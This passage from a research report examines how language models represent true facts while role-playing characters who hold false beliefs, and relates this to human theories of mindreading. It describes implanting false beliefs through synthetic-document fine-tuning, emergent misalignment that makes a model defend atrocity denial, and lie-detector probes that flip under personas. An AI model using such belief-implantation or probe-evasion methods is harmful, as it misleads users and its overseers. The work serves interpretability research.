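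The model's own knowledge seems to contaminate its portrayal of Darwin. He is supposed to accept both the truths and the falsehoods, yet the model mostly has him abandon the beliefs that are wrong by modern standards. The real Darwin's confidence could explain part of the difference, since he was presumably surer of everyday facts than of theories about light. Testing statements that people at the time held with equal confidence would help to separate the two explanations.

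The probe scores, again taken from layer 30, give some support to the idea that stored knowledge affects what the characters defend. After persona fine-tuning, models defended about 27% of statements that scored one standard deviation above the average and 7% of those one standard deviation below it. The correlation was weak, at 0.21.

For comparison, the study includes models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Nobody asks these models to play a character. In Llama, this training lifted false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. The model defended 56% of the false claims in the behavioural test and reasoned from 82% of them. However, it also defended harmless factual errors, so a high defence rate can reflect a general tendency to defend false claims.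 This explanation fits the Open Character Training models less well, because they defended only 13.5% of the falsehoods their characters would have rejected.

### When the fact itself changes

In role-play, the character is meant to be wrong while the model's knowledge stays the same. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change the knowledge itself in *Believe It or Not*. Their most successful method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, begins with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, such as one where people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A language model then writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted. The researchers train the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

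They measured *belief depth*, or how closely an implanted claim behaves like real knowledge, in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that used the claim indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. To test robustness, they told the model that it had learned something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes to check whether the claim resembled a known truth in the model's activations.

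Slocum and colleagues compared this training with the best of 20 system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. With both methods, Llama 3.3 70B used most of the claims in its work, but the prompted model often abandoned them under pressure. The model trained on documents kept them, except some that contradicted basic knowledge. One model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

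Standard truth probes didn't show this difference in robustness. After either a convincing prompt or document training, they mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But the prompt hadn't changed the weights, and the prompted model often returned to the original fact when challenged. A reversed probe reading is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a fact.

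A prompt about cakes reverses a truth probe, while a prompt about Darwin barely raises the truth scores of his errors. This may be because a convincing prompt about cakes describes the world, whereas the Darwin prompt describes who is speaking. A model that keeps a character's views apart from its own should respond differently to the two. The studies also used different layers and question formats, so this explanation needs a test that varies only the prompt.

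To look for subtler signs of disbelief, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on examples from both groups and on claims they had not implanted, then tested each probe on a claim it hadn't seen. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but not the most plausible ones. Document training can evidently change a stored fact more deeply than prompted role-play does. That would also make it useful for testing attribution, because a model could then hold a "fact" that no ordinary character shares.

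Evidence from a different tool, the *Jacobian lens*, suggests that prompting alone leaves signs of disbelief in a model. The lens estimates how an activation in a middle layer would influence the model's eventual output, and translates the activation into words. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used it to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" surfaced in Qwen3-8B. These words surfaced much more strongly when the unmodified model's system prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact.

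During that measurement, the unmodified model was processing answers written by another version of Qwen, because its own answers didn't treat the claim as true. The words might therefore reflect a reaction to the other model's mistaken text. But Sutradhar and Roger found similar results when the model only read the prompt. Their prompts stated each claim in a plain sentence without trying to persuade, so the result doesn't directly contradict the reversed probes in the cake experiments. The prompts also didn't attribute the claim to a character. Still, the experiment shows that a model can register a conflict between a prompt and its stored facts, and it would be worth repeating with a persona prompt.

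### Truth readings that flip with the role

Some truth readings reverse during role-play. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model gradually takes on the role of a spiritual authority on chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At the start, the reading of the model's activations distinguished correct from incorrect answers about chakras, but by the end it rated the incorrect answers as more factual. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

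Lampinen and colleagues tried to make their probe robust by training it partly on prompts in which it was "opposite day" and the model should give wrong answers. This was meant to keep the probe from simply learning which answer the situation called for. The probe still flipped, though the effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in one with 4 billion.

They interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows, and one of their experiments strongly supports that. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the reading flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. A model is very unlikely to forget and relearn a fact each time the speaker changes. However, whether a model is conscious is a poor example of a stored fact, so the chakra questions matter more here. Science-fiction stories that the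 model had supposedly written on request caused much smaller shifts, which suggests that the role the model plays matters more than the presence of false content.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give a reason to think some flips come from the probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models play 15 characters who contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They first checked that each model gave the right answer as an ordinary assistant, so every item involves a fact the model has stored. They then placed both the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same persona prompt, and measured how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

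The table shows results for Llama, with separate tests in the last two columns. In one, the prompt introduces Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the probe has to rank 42 above 13. In the other, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it.

| How the researchers trained the probe | Same persona prompt | Nora | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
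| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three probes largely detected whether an answer followed the prompt rather than whether it was true. A persona prompt calls for the character's false answer, which would lower these probes' scores even if the model's knowledge hadn't changed. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the fourth probe, whose training also included questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No" when the right answer was yes. It learned to recognise the true answer even when that answer broke the instruction. Its perfect score on formatting is unsurprising because its training targeted that problem, but it also performed best with the personas, scoring 0.998 for the medieval physician.

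The first probe resembles the one in the Darwin study, but von Klinski and colleagues read it at layer 18. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe worked in Llama's chat format only at deeper layers, so the low score may be partly due to the choice of layer.

In the persona test, the true answers all come from the assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could benefit from differences in style. Having the physician state the truth in his own voice would control for this. The Nora test avoids the problem because its two answers differ only in the number. It is also close to the case of Anna and Sydney, since the prompt includes a belief that contradicts a stored fact. On Gemma 4 31B, the ordinary statement-trained probe ranked Nora's 13 above 42 almost every time (0.001), while the new probe ranked every pair correctly. A fact that seems lost with one probe can therefore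 be readable with another. But the prompt also mentions 42 as the number Nora rejects, so the model only has to recognise that it is correct, not recall it.

It is still unclear why the probe trained on opposite-day prompts flipped and this one didn't. Von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line persona prompt and a single question, whereas the chakra role developed over a conversation. The probes also read different tokens, "Yes" or "No" in one study and the marker at the end of the answer in the other. Applying the new probe to the chakra conversation would show whether it also fails in a long role-play. The new probe's lowest scores in Llama, around 0.89, were for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. The "false" answers are true in those characters' worlds, so one would expect the model to represent them differently from a physician's mistakes.

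### Override, suppression or frame separation

The scores for the physician and Nora make complete suppression unlikely, but partial suppression is still possible. A probe can rank every true answer above every false one even if the difference between them has shrunk by half, and none of these tests requires the model to produce the missing fact.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring recall. For example, they told a model that the capital of France is New York, then asked it for the capital. They used only questions that the models could answer correctly without the false claim. They took the model's activations as it reasoned and inserted them in place of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the continuation mentioned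 Paris or New York. Averaging the results over layers and tokens gives a dominance score for each city.

Without the false claim, the true answer led by a median of 0.61 across questions in Llama and 0.45 in Gemma. With the claim, its lead fell to 0.21 in Llama, and in Gemma the false answer led by 0.35. The difference between the scores predicted the final answer, and amplifying one of the candidates switched the answer to it in 67–85% of cases. Override predicts these results for a plain knowledge conflict. But a smaller lead could also mean that the model's representation of the true answer had weakened, and a model that writes "I know it is Paris" while reasoning thereby puts Paris into its activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues didn't examine what a mistaken character believed.

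Some evidence suggests that models represent what a character accepts separately from what is true. In the Darwin study, a probe distinguished falsehoods the characters accepted from those they rejected with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. Frame separation requires this kind of information, but models don't use it well after persona fine-tuning, since their Darwin usually doesn't defend the aether against doubters.

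The character's retreat under a mild challenge fits override better. The role supports the false claim, the challenge weakens that support, and the stored fact regains its influence. The gap between 64.9% for truths and 14.2% for falsehoods suggests that some contamination also occurs. For characters created by prompts or light fine-tuning, the evidence therefore best supports the view that the stored fact survives and competes with the character's belief, even though the activations contain the information needed to separate the two more cleanly.

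The terms "suppression" and "override" apply only if the model still stores the fact and would give it outside the role. Training on synthetic documents can replace the stored fact, and then neither term fits. Open Character Training seems to begin to replace it in the larger model.

The steering test suggested earlier for Anna and Canberra could check this account of prompted role-play. While the model plays Darwin, the experimenter would push its activations along the truth direction that von Klinski and colleagues found, and see whether it stops saying that the aether exists.

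## What theories of human mindreading predict for models

People face a similar problem to a model playing Darwin. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has to handle that knowledge somehow when working out what Anna will say. Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of inference *mindreading*, and they have argued since the 1980s about how people do it. A language model may not work in any of the ways their theories describe for human minds. But each theory specifies what role the attributor's own knowledge plays, so each can be used to predict how a model will behave when it has stored the relevant fact.

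### What each theory does with the attributor's own knowledge

According to *simulation theory*, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman took up soon afterwards, people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. To predict where Sally will look for her ball, an onlooker pretends that the ball is still in the box, reasons from that pretence as usual, and attributes the result to Sally. The onlooker also knows that the ball is under the basket and has to keep this out of the pretence. Goldman explains egocentric errors as failures to "quarantine" such knowledge. Gordon holds that the onlooker starts from their own view of the world and adjusts it only where Sally's situation requires. Heal defends a narrower version that covers only how a person would reason from a given set of thoughts to a conclusion.

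Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind* that leakage should then run in both directions. Pretending that gold lies in the west of a yard puts a simulator into a state much like believing it, which could affect where the simulator digs.

*Theory-theory* holds that people apply a body of information about minds. *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, by Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, compares this to the rough physics that people use to predict how objects will move. Heal, whom Stich and Nichols quote in *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, allows that the information may be mostly tacit, and perhaps only "a melange of low level rules of thumb". It could even be stored in a neural network, so a transformer could have it too. On this view, the attributor doesn't need to use their own knowledge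 of geography to predict Anna's answer. But the theory may contain a rule that people usually believe what is true, and to apply that rule the attributor has to consult their own view of the truth.

Nichols and Stich later combined elements of both approaches in *Mindreading* (2003). They describe a mental workspace, the "Possible World Box", that people use both for pretence and for representing how someone else sees the world. This representation starts as a copy of the attributor's own beliefs, and the attributor then replaces the ones that don't fit. The attributor therefore assumes that Anna also believes Paris is the capital of France, but replaces Canberra with Sydney as her capital of Australia. Whether they also place her parliament in Sydney depends on how thoroughly they replace related beliefs.

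Alan Leslie's account also starts from a default, but adds a mechanism for overriding it. In Leslie, Friedman and German (2004), *Core mechanisms in ‘theory of mind’*, one process generates a few candidate contents for Sally's belief, always including the true one, and another selects among them. The true content is the most salient at first, so to attribute a false belief, a person has to inhibit it. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005), in *Belief-desire reasoning as a process of selection*, give a good reason for this default. A marble has one real location but could have indefinitely many false ones, so without further information the real one is always the best guess.

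In Leslie's theory, inhibition lowers the standing of the true location as a candidate for *Sally's* belief. The onlooker still remembers where the marble is, so this isn't suppression as this report defines it, although the term suggests it. Among the invented logits for Sydney and Canberra, the closest match is the case where the model recalls Canberra in full and a later layer subtracts from its score, which counts as override. Leslie, German and Polizzi add that the process could equally well be described as lower activation or lower subjective probability. We can't distinguish these descriptions by behaviour alone, just as we can't tell from behaviour whether a sentence raises Sydney's score or lowers all the others.

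The main evidence for inhibition comes from a harder version of the Sally story. Sally wants to put a piece of fish under one of two boxes, but not the one with a sick kitten under it. While she is away, the kitten moves to the other box. She will avoid the box where she last saw it, so she will go to the one where it is now. Only about 35% of four- and five-year-olds who pass the ordinary test get this right. When a third, empty box is added, two answers are correct. Of the six-year-olds who could solve the two-box version, 93% chose the kitten's new box, while adults tend to choose the empty one. Leslie and colleagues propose that children apply two inhibitions at once, one for the false belief and one for the wish to avoid, and that these cancel out. Adults would favour the empty box if the true location stayed inhibited after they had worked out the belief, though Leslie and colleagues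 leave open whether that is the explanation.

### How far their own knowledge biases adults

If adults regularly let their own knowledge influence the beliefs they attribute to others, that would support theories that start from the attributor's own view. A model trained on human writing might also learn the habit by imitation. The experiment psychologists cite most often for this habit in adults is from Birch and Bloom (2007), *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*.

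In a study by Birch and Bloom, participants read that Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Denise then moves the violin and rearranges the four containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Some participants learned that the violin was in the red container, and others only that it was in "another container". All estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each container first. Vicki saw none of the changes, so knowing where the violin is should not affect the estimates. Participants who knew it was in the red container gave that container 34% on average and the blue one 59%, while those who didn't know gave them 23% and 71%. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container, which was not where the blue one had been, had no such effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults when they can see a plausible reason for the character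 to act on it.

For the red container, the effect size *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.47. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven more times, with 3,074 people in total, and estimated *d* at 0.20. Weighting their published averages by the number of participants gives 25.7% for people who knew and 21.0% for people who didn't. In single experiments, the difference ranged from a negligible reversal to 11 points. In the combined data, knowledge had no reliable effect on ratings of the blue container.

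The task may also measure things other than egocentrism. In two of the seven experiments, people who knew the violin was in the purple container also rated the red one higher on average than the uninformed group did, although their knowledge gave them no reason to favour red. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that keeping several versions of events in mind, or noticing what the experimenter is interested in, could shift the ratings in either direction.

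Another attempt, Bridgers and Frank's *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'*, found no significant effect of knowing about the red container among 225 participants. This is weak evidence against a small effect, because reliably detecting a *d* of 0.20 takes about 394 people per group, and their groups had 65 to 87.

O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, looked for egocentric bias while people were answering. Participants watched a man move keys from one cup to another while a woman either watched or was out of the room. They then moved a computer mouse from the bottom of the screen to "red" or "blue" in the top corners. If the real location attracts people, their mouse paths should bend towards it specifically when they report a false belief. Three experiments found no sign of this. People did make more errors on questions about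 beliefs than on questions about reality, and more after videos in which the woman missed the move. But these two effects did not combine in the way egocentric bias predicts.

O'Connor and colleagues also list several studies that did find an effect with the containers, so we can't conclude that adults have no such bias. They are more sceptical of another task, in which people mark a point along a continuous strip to show where a character will search, and the marks tend to shift towards the real location. When O'Connor and colleagues removed answers that were simply wrong from the data behind *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (Bernstein, 2021), the shift among adults under 65 was no longer significant.

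Bernstein's study also found no correlation between errors about false beliefs and hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how well one could have predicted it. Both look like failures to set knowledge aside, so they should have been correlated if a single general weakness caused them. A researcher who finds that a model's knowledge leaks into one kind of role-play therefore shouldn't assume that it will leak into another.

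All these false-belief tasks use a location that participants learned a few minutes earlier. *The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) offers a closer human parallel to a stored fact. In it, people studied facts and estimated how many novices would know them. Studying made their estimates worse, even though they relied less on their own experience as they studied, and reducing that reliance further didn't help. The study concludes that they lacked good cues about what novices know. Models may have the same difficulty when they simulate Ms. Olson, because a model that keeps the melting point of aluminium out of her answer still needs cues about which quantities she does know.

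The human effect is so small that imitation of human writing poorly explains the larger leaks in models, such as GPT-5.5 answering most questions about Beth Harmon on behalf of people who had never heard of her. But the tasks differ considerably, and nobody told the people who read about Vicki to "select the correct answer".

### Why leakage does not show simulation

Suppose a prompt says that Anna believes the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a model says she thinks the Australian parliament is in Canberra. A simulationist can call this a failure of quarantine. For Nichols and Stich, the model replaced one default belief but left a related one in place. Leslie would say that it failed to inhibit the true content. A theory-theorist can say that it misapplied its rule that people believe what is true. All four accounts also predict that a model will credit Ben, about whom the prompt says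 nothing, with knowing that the capital of France is Paris. So neither leakage nor default attribution is evidence for one account over the others.

Models seem to use the same router for what someone believes, what a painting shows and what was true in the past. This doesn't show which account is right either, since all of them are compatible with a general mechanism for keeping two values apart.

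Some predictions do differ. If models simulate, attributing a false belief to Anna should make the model's own answer drift towards Sydney, and by more than a sentence that merely mentions Sydney, such as one about her cousin there. The human evidence for this reverse leakage is thin. Samuel and colleagues buried a ball in a long tray of sand and moved it while another person was absent. In two experiments, participants who searched for the ball themselves were biased towards the place where the other person thought it was, by about 1% of the tray's length. A larger experiment with 64 people found no bias. Samuel and colleagues accept that this could be because these participants knew only that the ball had moved, not where to, and so had no belief of their own for a simulated one to distort. In EoBench, presenting a falsehood as someone's belief was among the less persuasive ways of phrasing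 it to models, which is not what we would expect if models simulate.

Leslie's account suggests a test with the sick kitten's role played by a capital city. Anna wants to stay out of Australia's capital because of a protest, and she believes that the capital is Sydney. Will she book a hotel in Sydney, Canberra or Perth? Canberra and Perth both fit her belief. If the model inhibited Canberra in order to attribute "Sydney" to her, and some of the inhibition remained, it should choose Perth more often than in a control story where she simply wants to avoid Sydney. Contamination would also count against Canberra, because a model that had slipped into thinking she knows the real capital would have her avoid it. But that model should sometimes send her to Sydney, and an inhibiting one shouldn't. (A model might also pick Canberra because stories enjoy sending people into the very thing they are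 avoiding, so the test needs plain, report-like prompts.)

### Implanting a fact and asking about other people

The most useful difference between the theories is where default attributions come from. A model might attribute the answer "Paris" to people because that is the answer it has stored as fact, or because people in its training text say "Paris". For almost any true and well-known fact, both sources give the same answer. They would give different answers if an experimenter changed the fact in the model's weights without changing anything the model has learned about people's beliefs.

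An experimenter could, for example, train a model until it answers, with no help from the prompt, that the capital of Mongolia is Darkhan, when it is really Ulaanbaatar. The experimenter would then ask the model what three people would say the capital is. The first is an adult who answers a quiz question with confidence, so the model can't reply that the person doesn't know. The second is a historian of Mongolia, and the third is Nomin, whom the prompt describes as convinced that the capital is Erdenet.

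| Account | Confident adult | Historian | Nomin | Nomin, if the model slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Darkhan | Darkhan | Erdenet | Darkhan |
| Nichols and Stich, or Leslie: own belief as the default | Darkhan | Darkhan | Erdenet | Darkhan |
| Theory with the rule "people believe what is true" | Darkhan | Darkhan | Erdenet | Darkhan |
| Theory with stored information about what people say | Ulaanbaatar | Ulaanbaatar | Erdenet | Ulaanbaatar |

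Three of the four rows are identical. The test can show whether attributions follow the model's own facts, but not that the model simulates. The prompt contains the correct answer for Nomin, so only errors are informative in her case.

The gap between the historian and the quiz player may be a little more informative. Pure projection gives no reason to treat them differently, because nothing in either description conflicts with the model's view. A theory about who knows what would make the historian more likely to know the truth, and so would shift the historian's answer further toward Darkhan than the quiz player's. If the historian's answer shifted less, the likely reason is that the model has stored a lot of text about what historians say.

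If the model has a confident adult say "Ulaanbaatar", that could also be because the implant was too weak to work in a sentence about a person. A control question should mention a person but no belief: "A woman flies to the capital of Mongolia. In which city does she land?" Only items where the model also answers "Darkhan" to this question should count.

A convenient measure is how much of the change in the model's own answers reaches the answers it gives for someone else:

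pass-through = rise in "Darkhan" for the person / rise in "Darkhan" for the model itself

In an invented example, training raises the model's own "Darkhan" answers from 0% to 90% and the quiz player's from 0% to 80%, so pass-through is 80 / 90, or 0.89. A value near 1 supports the first three rows of the table, and a value near 0 supports the last row.

A test that distinguishes simulation from a theory containing the truth rule has to use something other than a fact. In the 1990s Stich and Nichols pointed to quirks of human decision-making that people don't know they have. For example, people who picked their own lottery ticket want much more money for it than people who were handed one, and those who only hear about the experiment tend not to predict this. Someone simulating the ticket holders should predict it, because the same quirk would operate in the simulation. Simulationists answer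 that imagining the situation from a description is a poor substitute for being in it, and Heal's narrower version of simulation theory doesn't cover irrational quirks.

An experimenter could train a model to always take the first of two equally good options, without using any text that describes the habit. The model would then be asked which of two identical pens Maria will take. If it simulates her, it should predict that she will take the first. If it uses a theory that contains no information about the habit, it has no reason to predict this. The question should name the pens in the opposite order from the story, because otherwise a model that merely repeats the first option in the question would look like one that simulates Maria.

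### Documents that imply what people believe

The Mongolian test depends on changing the fact alone, but training on synthetic documents, the most effective method Slocum and colleagues found, also changes what people appear to believe. Each document has an apparent author who believes the claim, and usually readers who will come to believe it. Tens of thousands of articles that call Darkhan the capital depict a world in which journalists, scholars and their readers all think so, even if none of them contains the word "believe". A model that looked up what people say would then answer "Darkhan" for the quiz player too, and the difference between the rows of the table would disappear.

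Some claims are unsuitable because they are partly about people. A model can't learn the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F without learning something about what bakers think. Claims about capital cities are better but not perfect, since a city is a capital partly because people treat it as one. Claims about chemical constants and the depths of lakes avoid that problem, but few people have any opinion about them for the model to predict.

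Another option is to edit the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, which replaces one answer with another for a given subject and needs no articles, and therefore no authors or readers. But it often implanted one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief, so the model might fail the control question about the flight. Such methods also tend to act on what the model retrieves when it reads the subject's name. If reading "Mongolia" also makes the model retrieve what people say about Mongolia, the edit could change that along with the fact.

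A better control would keep the believers and remove the fact. The experimenter would train a second copy of the model on the same articles, each with a note in front saying that the article is wrong about the capital. Both copies read equally many authors who think that it is Darkhan, but only the first has reason to accept it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the second copy answers "Darkhan" 5% of the time for itself and 30% of the time for the quiz player. The corrected figure compares the two copies:

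pass-through = (80 − 30) / (90 − 5) = 50 / 85 ≈ 0.59

After correcting for the implied believers, more than half of the change in the model's own answers would then still appear in the answers it attributes to the quiz player. The correction isn't exact, because marking an article as wrong also makes its author look unusual, and because a model may learn the claim despite the warning, which would show in its own answers.

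It is also unclear what "the model's own answer" means. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list this question among twelve open problems for research on changing what models know. A model may have a single set of beliefs, or it may express the beliefs of different agents depending on the context, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. If the assistant is another such character, its answer "Darkhan" is also a belief the model attributes to a character. High pass-through would show that the assistant and the quiz player draw on a common source, but that source need not be the model's view of the world in any further sense.

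One way around this is to give the model a coding task, as Slocum and colleagues did when they tested generality. If a model trained on the claim that Darkhan is Mongolia's capital writes a program that sends official mail for Mongolia's parliament there, it has used the claim without answering as any particular person. The experimenter can then compare the quiz player's answer with the city used in the program instead of with the assistant's answer.
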